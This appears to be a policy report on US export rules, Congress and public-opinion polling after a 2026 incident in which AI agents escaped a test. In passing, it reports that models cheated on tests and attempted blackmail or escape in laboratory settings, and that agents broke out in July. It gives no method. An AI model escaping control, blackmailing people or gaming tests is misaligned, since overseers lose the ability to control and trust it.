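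### A chip rule and a spy scandal

On 16 November the Commerce Department issued an interim rule on a loophole that had let Chinese developers rent restricted American chips in data centres outside China. The rule concerned China's access to chips, not runaway agents. It came 18 days after newspapers began reporting a scandal over Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, and a woman whom American officials suspected of working for Chinese intelligence.

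Lau and colleagues mention the rule in their account of the scandal but don't say that one caused the other. They do say the scandal prompted a push in Congress for investigations and stricter export controls, and that lawmakers revised bills they had already introduced as part of that push. Like mad cow disease in the 1990s, the scandal seems to have helped people who already had a proposal. The Commerce Department could act without a new law because it already had legal power over exports, whereas the Kill Switch Act would create a power to shut down AI systems.

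Voters also made some binding rules themselves. In November they passed more than 40 ballot measures restricting data centres, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). These measures could slow AI's growth, but much of the public opposition is about electricity, water and noise, and the opposition began before July.

The elections gave Democrats control of both houses of Congress from January, with 56 Senate seats and at least 259 in the House. A safety bill will need four Republican senators to end a filibuster, the delaying tactic that takes 60 votes to stop. If Trump vetoes the bill, overriding him will take 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republicans in the House. Some Republicans have backed proposals to slow AI down, but Trump has resisted anything that might hold the industry back.

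### Public opinion before and after July

Americans were wary of AI before the break-in, and the polls show at most a modest change since. Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found on 30 September that 53 percent expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, little changed from March. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll reported by The Straits Times, 39 percent said in September that AI was having a negative effect on society, up from 36 percent in August and the highest since Reuters/Ipsos began asking in March. The September poll had 1,277 respondents, and chance alone can produce a difference of nearly 4 points between two polls of that size.

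Comparing different polls would be even more misleading. The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* reports an October survey in which 57 percent called AI bad for society, 18 points more than Reuters/Ipsos had found in September. But nearly everyone in the October survey chose good or bad, while half of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents were unsure or gave no answer. *No matter how you ask, more Americans are negative than positive* (Roser 2026) compared five surveys and found that the percentages varied with the wording, but negative answers outnumbered positive ones in all five. Pew, for example, found 52 percent more concerned than excited and 9 percent more excited than concerned.

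YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports growing worry in late September. By then the break-in had been public for two months, and AI companies had just called for a slowdown, news that 69 percent of respondents in the Reuters/Ipsos poll said they had followed. A researcher at Anthropic had also resigned, warning that AI might wipe out humanity. These warnings may have worried people more than the break-in did, but the polls can't separate the two effects.

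People's fears don't match the July incident very closely. Quinnipiac found that 52 percent were more concerned about people using AI to do harm, while 33 percent were more concerned about AI agents acting on their own. In the October survey, 73 percent saw a high risk of AI hacking secure systems and 33 percent saw a high risk of human extinction. Sixty-two percent saw a high risk that people will lose the ability to make their own decisions without AI, a slow kind of harm that no dramatic event had shown them.

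Americans also want things that are hard to combine. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) found that most want AI to slow down, very few want it to stop, and most think the United States must develop it faster than China. When Reuters/Ipsos asked people to choose, 73 percent preferred safe development to staying ahead of other countries, and 23 percent said the opposite. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) describes an AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent said AI was developing too fast and about eight in ten said it was very important for the government to keep it under human control.

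### Do repeated incidents dull concern?

*If Anyone Builds It* predicted in August 2025 that people would get used to AI misbehaviour. Models had already cheated on tests, and in laboratory settings some had attempted blackmail or escape, and it described humanity's response as "a collective shrug". It expected that a slightly more competent escape attempt would be old news by the time it happened, and that a successful one would come too late.

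*The myth of AI warning shots as cavalry* describes another way warnings can become less effective. After a near miss, some people conclude that the danger is real, and others that it was exaggerated, since nothing terrible happened. The essay's example is the Cold War, when commanders nearly launched nuclear weapons several times. Trump has called the warnings about AI a "hoax", so the view that the danger is exaggerated has support at the top of the American government.

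So far the evidence points slightly against the public getting used to AI incidents. When AI agents escaped from a test in 2026, it was major news. In an exit poll, 56 percent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, but the question combined the two, so the result doesn't show how many voters were thinking about safety. More than two dozen House members have joined a new AI safety caucus. But polls that repeat the same question cover only a few months, which is too short to show whether people will react less to a tenth incident than to the first.

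Developers and officials could become complacent even if the public doesn't. If Anyone Builds It compares AI companies unfavourably with NASA, which lost three astronauts in the Apollo 1 fire of 1967. NASA's engineers understood every part of the spacecraft, so they could trace the probable cause to damaged wiring near a leaking coolant line and redesign the cabin. When a model misbehaves, developers mostly retrain it until the behaviour becomes rare, without finding out exactly what caused it. The comparison fits security failures like the one in July less well, because investigators can study how agents got out of a test without fully understanding the model. The new caucus plans to assess what caused such incidents and advise Congress, which will have to decide whether the companies must share the evidence.
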